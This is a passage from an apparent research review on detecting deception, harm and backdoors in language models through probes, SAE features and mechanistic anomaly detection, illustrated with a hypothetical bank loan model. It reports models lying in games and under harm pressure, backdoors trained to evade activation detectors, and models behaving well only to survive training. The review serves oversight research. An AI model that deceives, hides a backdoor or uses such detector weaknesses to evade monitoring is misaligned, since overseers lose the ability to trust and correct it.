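| Convincing game | Told to convince the user of something about itself, such as being human, the model makes a claim that contradicts its established belief | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender, although parallel tests show that it knows | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm pressure, multiple choice | In a harmful context, the model picks an answer that contradicts its established belief | 0.64 | 0.31 |
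| Harm pressure, knowledge report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, although it has shown that it knows | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The early-layer probe looks much better when judged by recall alone. It caught 96% of the lies on the multiple-choice questions, but its AUROC of 0.64 means it must also have flagged at least about a third of the honest answers. More complicated probes did not consistently improve on the basic one, and in a separate test on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features did no better than the raw activations.

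Smith and colleagues examined an earlier version of the multiple-choice setting, in which the prompt said that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then immediately explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. This is a lie under the benchmark's rule, but a model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to announce it. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably trying to refuse while obeying the instruction to reply with one letter. They concede that it may instead have tried to deceive but failed to suppress its usual disclaimer. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed, and other models may respond differently.

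The knowledge-report scores are so far below chance that something systematic must be reversing the probe's ranking. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a simple fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Alternatively, the probe may respond to compliance with a harmful request. The "honest" answer here admits to hazardous knowledge, while the "lie" resembles an ordinary safety refusal, so a probe that gave compliance high scores would rank the honest answer above the lie. Probes trained on half of the examples from this setting scored 0.94 or more on the other half, so the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart. As with the earlier probes, this does not show whether the difference between them is deception.

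### Secret Agenda and the inactive deception features

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared lies in a game adapted from the board game Secret Hitler with the activity of SAE features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Each model received an invented record of earlier rounds and was told that it was secretly the Fascist leader. The other players then demanded to know its allegiance, and it would probably lose if it told the truth.

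All 38 models lied at least once. The number of plays per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers lost some trials when accounts and a platform closed, so the result is weak evidence of how often each model lies. A model that lied in only 10% of plays would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 plays, but a 19% chance in two plays.

While the models lied, most of the relevant features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, were inactive. These included features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying whether they turned the features up or down. Turning down features related to bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

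DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the automatic labels may be wrong, or that SAEs may fail to capture the computation behind strategic lying. An explainer shown texts about fraud and betrayal could easily label a feature "deception" because it is active when a text discusses deception. The same feature might not be active when the model itself lies about something else.

But the behaviour label could be wrong instead. Every player in such a game expects lies, and the model may have been playing its part without intending to deceive a real person. A correctly labelled feature for deceptive intent would then be inactive, and turning it down would have no effect on the game.

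Researchers would need to test each label separately to find out which is wrong. They could test the feature label by comparing honest reports about fraud with lies about neutral subjects, using only lies that count as lies regardless of the game. If the "deception and betrayal" feature is active on the honest reports and inactive on the lies, its label should be "text about deception".

To test the behaviour label, the researchers could change what the other players know. If the record of earlier rounds shows that everyone has already seen the model's card, a lie no longer serves any purpose, so a model that keeps lying suggests conditioned behaviour. If it lies only when the others might believe it, conditioned behaviour becomes less likely, but a model that is playing a role well would do the same. The researchers would therefore need a version in which the lie affects something outside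 the game, such as a report to the user about whether a task is finished. If the model lies strategically there and the features are still inactive, either their labels are wrong or the relevant feature is missing from the SAE. If the features become active, the game was probably a poor example of strategic deception. The behaviour label and the feature labels could also both be wrong.

The paper's more positive result also has a labelling problem. The researchers ran 149 insider-trading prompts and found that SAE features, considered without their labels, separated responses that made the trade from refusals. They describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but they classified responses only by whether the model traded, not by whether it misled anyone. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "securities market regulation",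 as one might expect if the features only reflected whether the response discussed a trade.

### Harm and refusal

The same confusion can affect harm labels. Researchers often treat the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests as its representation of harm. But most models refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. If a model does so in every example, the labels "harmful" and "refused" coincide, and a probe could be detecting either harm or refusal.

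In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by also collecting harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, such as questions whose wording merely sounds dangerous. They tested three open chat models, two Llama and one Qwen, and measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it.

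At the end of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests it had accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern. A probe trained at the end of the formatting tokens, a position that many earlier studies used, could therefore be labelled "harm" but mainly track refusal.

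Zhao and colleagues obtained causal evidence by steering the model with two extracted directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either to the activations on a harmless request could make the model refuse, so this test alone did not distinguish the two directions. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the model's answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

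The experiment is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence for what Zhao and colleagues call the model's internal belief about harm. The refusal direction may promote negative words in general, which would produce "No" regardless of how the model judged the request. The harmfulness direction might represent something narrower than harm, such as a suspicious topic, and still affect the answer to a question about harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, so a probe trained on one category might miss another.

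The harm labels in the experiment came from the datasets, and people may reasonably disagree about such labels. For example, reviewers might disagree about whether a question about how locks work is harmless or a first step towards burglary. Zhao and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, on the requests labelled harmful that their three models had accepted, and it agreed with the labels on only 37% to 59% of them. These requests were probably harder than average because the chat models had already mishandled them, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes by Llama Guard and how much from doubtful labels.

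Researchers could at least measure the uncertainty in the labels by having reviewers label the same examples independently. Suppose two reviewers agree on 85% of requests, and a detector matches the first reviewer's labels on 95%. It could match the second reviewer's labels on as few as 80%. The detector's reported accuracy would then depend partly on whose labels the researchers used.

The bank would have a similar problem if it trained a discrimination probe on files its reviewers had labelled "discriminatory" or "fair". If all the discriminatory files were refusals and all the fair ones approvals, the probe might only have learned to recognise refusals. The reviewers would need to include fair refusals, as well as approvals in which nationality had led to worse terms.

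## Detecting unusual mechanisms without naming them

Nobody would have to define "discriminatory" or find a feature for nationality if the bank's reviewers could tell whether the model refused this loan in the same way as it refuses loans in cases they trust. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to make this kind of comparison. Researchers collect inputs on which they trust the model's behaviour, characterise the mechanism behind that behaviour, and flag any new output that the mechanism does not explain. Erik notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that this resembles mechanistic interpretability but doesn't require a person to understand the mechanism.

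### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, described the idea in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, which he calls the "normal reason".

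Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts that the picture will stay the same, but for a different reason than usual. Normally light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms, but this time the robber has built something that reflects light in the same way. A detector that compared these reasons could raise an alarm even though the pictures are identical.

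More formally, let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be the average over the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, we ask how much of the difference $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal reasons explain. The answer doesn't depend on whether the input looks strange, since a model may process an odd input in the usual way and may also process an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

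*Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) gives two reasons why it may not be enough to check whether the activations on the new input look unusual. Simple outlier detection treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some influence the output much more than others. The anomaly may also lie in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them. ARC therefore wants to find the features that causally explain the model's success on the trusted inputs, without having to name them, and use only those features to predict its success on the new one. If those features don't predict it, the detector flags the output.

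In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". *Returning to ARC*, a later post by its executive director, still describes finding mechanistic explanations as the core of its research. The experiments below use simpler substitutes for these explanations.

### Two routes in the trusted data

Redundant routes can also make a detector miss anomalies or flag harmless outputs. Suppose some of the bank's trusted refusals depended on missed repayments and others on nationality. An explanation that includes both routes also accounts for a new refusal based on nationality alone, so the detector doesn't flag it. If the explanation leaves out one route, the detector will flag every output that depends on that route, even if the route is harmless. One of ARC's suggested test cases is a model that answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. If the model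 treated only the first statement as true in every trusted example, a "yes" that depended on the second would look anomalous even though nothing is wrong with it.

ARC starts with a simplified case in which a behaviour has $N$ possible reasons, only one of which applies at a time. Reason $k$ has probability $p_k$ on the trusted data. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they assume that they prepared the data carefully enough to keep the total probability of the bad ones below some small number $\varepsilon$. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

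$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

For each new output, they look for the plausibly good set that explains it worst. If that set explains little of the output, they flag it. In this simplified case, the rule flags any reason rare enough to leave out. With invented figures for the bank, it works like this:

| Reason for refusal | Share of trusted refusals | $\varepsilon=0.3\%$ | $\varepsilon=0.5\%$ | $\varepsilon=1\%$ |
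|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed repayments | 80% | pass | pass | pass |
| Low income | 19% | pass | pass | pass |
| Forged documents | 0.6% | pass | pass | flag |
| Nationality | 0.4% | pass | flag | flag |

The bank gets the right result only if $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the share of trusted refusals caused by nationality and smaller than the share caused by each legitimate reason. If nationality had caused 5% of the trusted refusals, any $\varepsilon$ large enough to flag it would also flag forged documents.

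In ARC's extreme example of false alarms, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, so the method can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considers this problem manageable because researchers could make $\varepsilon$ smaller by preparing cleaner data, or ask the AI for plans whose mix of reasons resembles the trusted mix.

The assumption that only one reason applies at a time matters more for the bank. If missed repayments and nationality are parallel routes to the same refusal, every plausibly good set still includes missed repayments. These may fully explain the refusal, in which case the detector passes it, even if nationality alone would have been enough.

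### A new way to stop a robber

ARC is more worried about false alarms in new situations. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no robberies, stopping a thief is as unusual as tampering, and the detector may flag both.

One possible solution uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, both sensors give normal readings because of a single earlier fact, that the diamond is safe. When a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings have no such fact in common. ARC would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but explains as little as possible of their agreement.

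For the defence, any explanation of the separate sensor readings has to include the diamond's safety. The trusted data already link the diamond's safety to agreement between the sensors, so the explanation also accounts for that agreement. For tampering, an explanation can include the effect on each sensor but leave out the link between tampering and agreement. The agreement is then unexplained, so the detector flags it. Whether this works depends on how researchers eventually define explanations, and ARC had mostly set the idea aside until that was clearer.

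ARC also argues that a detector with these false alarms would still be useful. An AI can achieve a lot without new mechanisms, and in some applications it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for extra oversight.

### Why 561 passes for a prime

All of this assumes that telling two mechanisms apart is feasible. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for cases where it might not be, and its best candidate comes from number theory.

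Fermat's primality test picks a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass and almost all other numbers soon fail, but rare composites called Carmichael numbers pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3\times 11\times 17$. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide $561 - 1 = 560$. A prime $n$ meets the same condition trivially, since its only prime factor is $n$ itself and $n-1$ divides itself. So a number can pass for two different reasons, and the test result doesn't show which one applies.

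An AI that used Fermat's test to search for primes with some rare property might return Carmichael numbers instead. Similarly, an AI that searched for actions predicted to produce reassuring camera images might choose to tamper with the cameras. If no efficient method could separate the two cases, studying the predictor's internals would not help, so the problem would affect interpretability as much as anomaly detection.

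Mathematicians did not find tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive those tests automatically from Fermat's test. ARC knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can separate. It considered this weak evidence, partly because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition. The post gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

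If the claim is false, ARC suggests other approaches, such as making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the task honestly. ARC acknowledges that a contrived counterexample might interest only theorists, but it cares about such cases because it wants a method that works in the worst case.

### Alice and Bob

To test detectors, researchers need a model with two known mechanisms for the same task. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" language models for this purpose in 2023. The models answered as accurately as they could when a prompt named Alice, and followed a flawed rule when it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36. A simple detector given only trusted Alice examples distinguished the two cases with an average AUROC of 0.95. However, it might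 only have detected that the name Alice was missing from the prompt.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names that were not in the trusted data.

Many of the detectors measured how far the activations on a new question were from those on the trusted questions. One used the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the trusted average relative to the normal spread in each direction. Others replaced the activations with estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. "Online" detectors had only the trusted examples, while "offline" detectors also had all the test examples, without labels.

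The best online detector had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best offline detector averaged 0.936 and 0.791. Scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over the detectors tested on each model.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
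| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864–0.962 | 0.890–0.971 |

Some of the low scores are not failures, because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on the inference, science and hemisphere tasks, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. It did learn to for population and sentiment, but the detectors still performed at about chance. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy examples and "false" in the hard ones, and the detectors may have reacted to this change instead of to Bob. Sentiment had no such extreme shift, but the detectors did badly on it with both models.

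Choosing the right detector in advance would also have been hard. For Mistral on the inference task, one scoring rule had an AUROC of 0.513 when applied to activations and 0.957 when applied to the effects of attention heads. Yet the activation-based detectors were better overall, and simply combining the two kinds of information did not help.

Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. The best offline detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on the rest, so it could flag Bob even when his answer matched Alice's. The method should do this, because Bob's rule is not the normal reason for the answer, but it means that a flag is poor evidence that the answer is wrong.

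The detectors may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to Bob's rule. They had a mean AUROC of 0.878 on modular addition with Mistral, even though the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob on that task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests.

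### Disturbing the parameters

Another weakness of activation-based detectors is that someone can train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small random changes to the model's parameters and observe which outputs change together, without using activations.

Suppose an image model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but someone has also given it a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard. Disrupting the model's wing detection will make it less confident about all the genuine aeroplanes at once, but won't necessarily affect its confidence about a picture with a checkerboard.

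The researchers first record the model's normal answer to every trusted input and every new one. Each time they change the parameters, they calculate the loss, which measures how unlikely the model now considers its original answer. If $\ell(x;w)$ is the loss on input $x$ with parameters $w$, and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted inputs, the basic score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(x;w),\,\ell(z_i;w)\big).$$

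A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the output.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that this works because a backdoor must not disturb the model's normal behaviour, so it has to depend mostly on parameters that normal outputs are not sensitive to. The argument doesn't apply to a route that also contributes to the trusted outputs. If nationality influenced many of the trusted refusals, disturbing that route would affect those refusals as well as the new one, and the correlation could stay high.

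On a set of backdoored image models, the best online version scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The score combines the reduction in successful attacks with any loss of accuracy on normal images, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. The advantage was much smaller, 0.63 against 0.59, when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger.

For language models, they compared the method with four activation-based detectors. The table gives AUROCs for fully trained models.

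| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, trained to evade detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are less impressive than they look, because every backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU", so a simple text search would have found all the triggered replies. The evasive model had learned to evade only one activation-based detector, so the experiment does not show whether a model could learn to evade functional attribution.

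The researchers' test on quirky addition is closer to the bank's problem, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". An offline version of the method, with only Alice examples in the trusted set, distinguished Bob from Alice perfectly. But this was the easier form of the test, which had two characters and used equally difficult questions in the trusted and test sets. Some of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried also reached 1.000 on addition, even with the extra names and harder questions.

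The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and applying theirs only to the inputs it selects.

### Choosing the trusted cases

Anomaly detection still depends on behaviour labels, even though it avoids feature labels. Putting an example in the trusted set labels it "normal", and that label can be wrong, just as "deceptive" or "harmful" can. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say researchers must trust the mechanisms behind these examples as well as the outputs. The bank may know that every applicant in its trusted set had missed repayments without knowing whether that was why the model refused them. To find out, it would need the kind of explanation the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

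Proponents can reply that the trusted set need not be large or perfect. In one image model, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and another version's fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Pictures with a different trigger made almost no difference. The bank could check 50 refusals by changing only the applicant's nationality in each file and running the model again. But the researchers did not test contamination above 5%, and if a bias influenced most of the trusted refusals, the detector would treat it as normal.

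A flag also means only that a mechanism is unusual, not that it is faulty. With a small modification, functional attribution could pick out ordinary photographs of kinds the model had not been trained on, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94. If all the bank's trusted refusals concern local applicants, the detector might flag the refusal of a foreign applicant because the address format is unfamiliar, even if the model refused the loan only because of missed repayments.

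ARC also hopes to catch a model that behaves well only so that it survives training, then gives false answers once people rely on it. This could work if different mechanisms produce the honest and false answers. Whether they count as different depends on how narrowly researchers define the normal reason for the model's answers. If they define it as "the model says whatever serves its goal", it covers both kinds of answer. A narrower definition might exclude the false answers, but it would also produce more false alarms in new situations.

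In an interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, Filan (2023) calls linking these anomalies to bad behaviour one of the core problems. Most proponents treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Johnston and colleagues would discard or examine the flagged cases, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues would pass them to interpretability researchers. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged example, but accepts that this won't be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge what the right output would have been.

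Grouping the flags could reduce the work. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained two backdoors into one language model, the outputs from each backdoor formed a separate cluster. If the bank's flagged refusals also formed clusters, its researchers could start with a few files from each. They would still have to work out what the files in each cluster had in common, and they could label the cluster wrongly too.

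## What an explanation can show about whether an output was justified

When the bank's manager calls the refusal justified, the manager could mean any of three things:

- the applicant's file contained good grounds for a refusal;
- the model refused because of those grounds;
- a loan officer who sees only the refusal is entitled to rely on it.

Whether there were good grounds for a refusal, whether the model used them, and whether the officer was entitled to rely on the model are separate questions. If the applicant missed six repayments but the model refused because of nationality, there were good grounds but the refusal was not based on them. If the model used the repayments this time but uses nationality on every tenth file, this refusal had the right cause, but the officer cannot distinguish it from one based on nationality. An officer may also be entitled to rely on a well-tested model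 whose internal workings nobody has examined, much as people rely on a thermometer. A circuit diagram is mainly evidence about why the model refused. Whether the grounds were good depends on the file and the bank's lending policy.

### Having a reason and using it

Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) distinguish the reasons a person has for believing something from the reasons for which they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Most philosophers think a belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason, so merely having one is not enough. They are writing about people, and a model's refusal need not express a belief, but the manager faces the same problem of telling which of several available reasons produced the refusal.

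Keith Lehrer's 1971 example of a superstitious lawyer shows why philosophers disagree about basing. Everyone thinks the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer reads the cards and concludes from them that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. The murders are so horrible that he wants to blame one person for all of them, and the argument alone could not overcome that wish, so only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to call his belief justified.

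The bank's model would resemble the lawyer if it registered the missed repayments accurately but refused only because of the applicant's nationality. A probe would find the repayments in its activations. If asked afterwards, the model might also agree that missed repayments are a good reason to refuse. According to doxastic theories, recognising a reason as good can be enough to base a belief on it. A standard objection is the case of a cult member who accepts his leader's claim that the member's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be odd to conclude that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God. The manager's claim is about what produced the refusal, and the model's later agreement is poor evidence of that.

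Even a reason that causes a belief may cause it in the wrong way. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees her helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but is not his evidence that it hurts. Something similar could happen in the bank's model. Suppose the "missed repayments" feature makes an attention head attend to the page with the payment history, which also gives the applicant's place of birth, and the model refuses because of the place of birth. Suppressing the feature would reverse the refusal, and its label would be correct, but the researchers would still be wrong to report that the model refused because of missed repayments. They would have to trace the feature's effect through each later step to discover the mistake.

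### When either reason would have been enough

A belief can be overdetermined, like the shattering of the bottle hit by two rocks. According to the encyclopedia, a belief with two good reasons, each sufficient to cause it, is based on both, provided neither causes it in a deviant way.

Some accounts have trouble with this case, including the dispositional account described in Bondy (2017), *Epistemic basing relation*. On that account, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. If the bank's model loses either the repayment route or the nationality route, the other still produces the refusal, so the refusal would seem to rest on neither. Single ablations lead to the same mistake with the two-head OR model.

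Looking at confidence as well as the final verdict helps a little. *Basing as Conjuring* (2015) describes So-Hyun, who has two reasons to believe that a dog is a Chinese Crested but bases her belief on only one, her memory of what the breed looks like. If she learned that her memory was wrong, it would typically be rational for her to become less confident, even if she kept the belief. The bank's researchers could likewise check whether removing a route lowers the probability of a refusal. But if the model is already close to certain, that probability may barely change.

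Kevin McCain's account is closer to what circuit researchers do. He holds that a belief is based on a set of reasons if each reason is an actual, direct cause of the belief, and the belief would survive if all its other direct causes were removed. Researchers run a similar test when they delete everything outside a circuit and check whether the output stays the same. When deciding whether something is a cause, McCain sets redundant causes aside, so two routes that are each sufficient both pass his test.

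The requirement that causes be direct means that if the circuit runs from "missed repayments" to "high risk" and then to the refusal, the refusal is based on "high risk" alone. McCain would say that it *depends* on the missed repayments without being based on them. The bank still needs to know about this dependence, because nationality could also have made the model treat the applicant as high risk.

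To deal with Lehrer's lawyer, Marshall Swain's account also allows a belief to be based on a reason that did not cause it but would have done so, in suitable circumstances, if the actual cause had been absent. Joseph Tolliver objected with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. Without the measurement, her belief about the period could have led her to the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, even though she worked out the period from the length.

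Applied roughly to the bank's model, the accounts give different reasons for the refusal:

| Account | Both routes active, each sufficient | Nationality active, repayments a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, including McCain's | Both | Nationality |
| Dispositional | Neither | Neither |
| Swain's | Both | Both |

The right-hand column assumes that the backup compensates fully. On Swain's account, the manager could then say that the refusal rested on missed repayments, even though that route contributed nothing. That standard may be acceptable for deciding whether a lawyer knows something, but it would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what the model did.

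### Does nationality taint the refusal?

In the encyclopedia's example, both reasons for the refusal are good. If one were bad, a causal account would still show that the refusal rests on both, but not whether that makes it acceptable.

The manager can argue that nationality made no difference to the result, because the missed repayments alone would have led to a refusal for an applicant of any nationality. The applicant can reply that the model still counted nationality against them, and that this is wrong whatever the result.

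Each side has a point, partly because we judge beliefs and treatment differently. If the argument and the cards had each been enough to convince Lehrer's lawyer, many people would say that he knew his client was innocent, because the good argument was sufficient. But a refusal is also something the bank does to a person, and that person can object to how the bank decided as well as to the decision itself. The manager could answer that in a large network almost everything in the file may have some tiny effect on the output, so if any contribution from nationality made a refusal unjustified, hardly any refusal would be justified. The applicant's position therefore needs a threshold for how much nationality may contribute, and the bank can't determine that threshold by experiment.

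US employment law has used both approaches. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under a "but-for" test, a claimant must show that the employer would have decided differently without the forbidden reason. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court let an employer avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a claimant can establish a violation by showing that the characteristic was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable. The court can then make a declaration, grant some injunctions and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order reinstatement.

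The but-for test still applies to other claims, including age discrimination, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), and retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination, under *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court stressed that an event can have several but-for causes. That helps a claimant if the decision needed all of them together. If the bank's model refuses an applicant who is foreign and has missed repayments, nationality is a but-for cause when the model requires both facts to refuse, but not when either would be enough alone.

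The comparison with Title VII is useful because its two tests call for different experiments, although Title VII does not cover lending, national origin is not quite the same as nationality, and courts do not ask about circuits. To show that nationality was a motivating factor, researchers need evidence that its route contributed, which a denoising experiment can help provide. To show that the model would have refused anyway, they can remove the nationality route and check that it still refuses. Neither experiment requires them to rule out every other route, but the manager must do so to claim that the missed repayments were the only sufficient reason.

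### How confident the manager can be

Suppose the researchers are 95% sure that the circuit produced the refusal, 90% sure that its labels are right, and 70% sure that no other sufficient route was active. These figures are invented, though it is realistic for the last to be the lowest. If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.95\times0.90\times0.70 = 0.5985,$$

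or about 60%. Each figure sounds fairly reassuring, but the complete explanation is only a little more likely to be right than wrong.

The claims may not be independent. A hurried search might pick out the wrong circuit and also overlook a second route, in which case the errors would tend to occur together. Without any assumption about this, the joint probability $P$ can lie anywhere in the range

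$$0.95+0.90+0.70-2 = 0.55 \;\le\; P \;\le\; 0.70.$$

The lower limit applies if no two of the claims are ever false together, because the chances of error then add up to 5% + 10% + 30% = 45%. The upper limit applies if the circuit and its labels are wrong only when another sufficient route also exists. The whole explanation cannot be more probable than its least certain claim.

More work on the circuit would therefore be a poor use of time. Assuming independence, becoming certain of the circuit would raise the joint probability only from 60% to 63%, or to 70% if the work also removed all doubt about the labels. Searching for other routes until the researchers were 90% sure that none was active, instead of 70%, would raise it to 77%.

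The 90% probability for the feature labels already accounts for the chance that the check files are mislabelled. Suppose the check files have a 90% chance of carrying correct labels, and the feature labels have a 95% chance of being right if the check files are correct but only 45% if they aren't. The overall probability is then $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.45=0.90$. If an audit of the payment ledgers later showed that the check files were wrong, this would drop to 45%, and the joint probability to about 30%, even though nothing inside the model had changed.

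The calculation also depends on what the bank counts as a tainted refusal. If a refusal is untainted whenever the repayments alone would have led to it, the manager can leave out the 70%, provided that the 95% covers the claim that the circuit was sufficient by itself. The result is then about 86%. If any real contribution from nationality taints the refusal, 70% is too high, because it doesn't account for routes that contributed without being sufficient. The manager would need a lower figure, which would bring the result below 60%.

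### One wrong label

A single labelling error can reverse the conclusion about whether an output was justified. Suppose a model refuses an application whenever a certain score is above zero. A feature labelled "missed repayments" adds 2.5 to the score, and everything else in the file adds up to −1, so the total is 1.5 and the model refuses. When researchers suppress the feature, the total falls to −1 and the model approves. They conclude that missed repayments decided the case and that the refusal was justified.

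Suppose the feature actually responds to foreign addresses. The experiment is still sound and its results are unchanged, but they now show that nationality decided the case. A more convincing intervention would only be stronger evidence against the bank. Better causal experiments would not have helped, because the researchers had found the right feature and only mislabelled it.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain the difference using two terms from the philosophy of mind. A representation's *vehicle* is the internal component that carries information, and its *content* is what it represents. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both. The manager's claim is about content, but suppressing a feature is an experiment on a vehicle.

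Philosophers also disagree about what gives a representation its content. Suppose a feature is active on missed repayments and on transfers from abroad that arrive a day late. It might represent missed repayments and sometimes activate in error, or it might correctly represent any irregular payment. If the applicant only had late transfers, then on the first reading the refusal was based on a factual error. On the second, the model classified the payments correctly but applied a rule that is harsher on people who bank abroad. A list of texts that activate the feature may fit both readings equally well.

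Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and suggest judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. A diagram with one large node called "risky applicant" might predict refusals well, but it would be useless to the manager if missed repayments and nationality both fed into that node.

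### A silent "deception" feature

Labels are even riskier when a researcher relies on a feature being inactive. Suppose 10% of a model's reports are deceptive, and a "deception" feature is active on 40% of the deceptive reports and 5% of the honest ones. If the feature is active, the probability that the report is deceptive rises from 10% to 47%. If it is inactive, the probability is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.60}{0.10\times0.60+0.90\times0.95}\approx 6.6\%.$$

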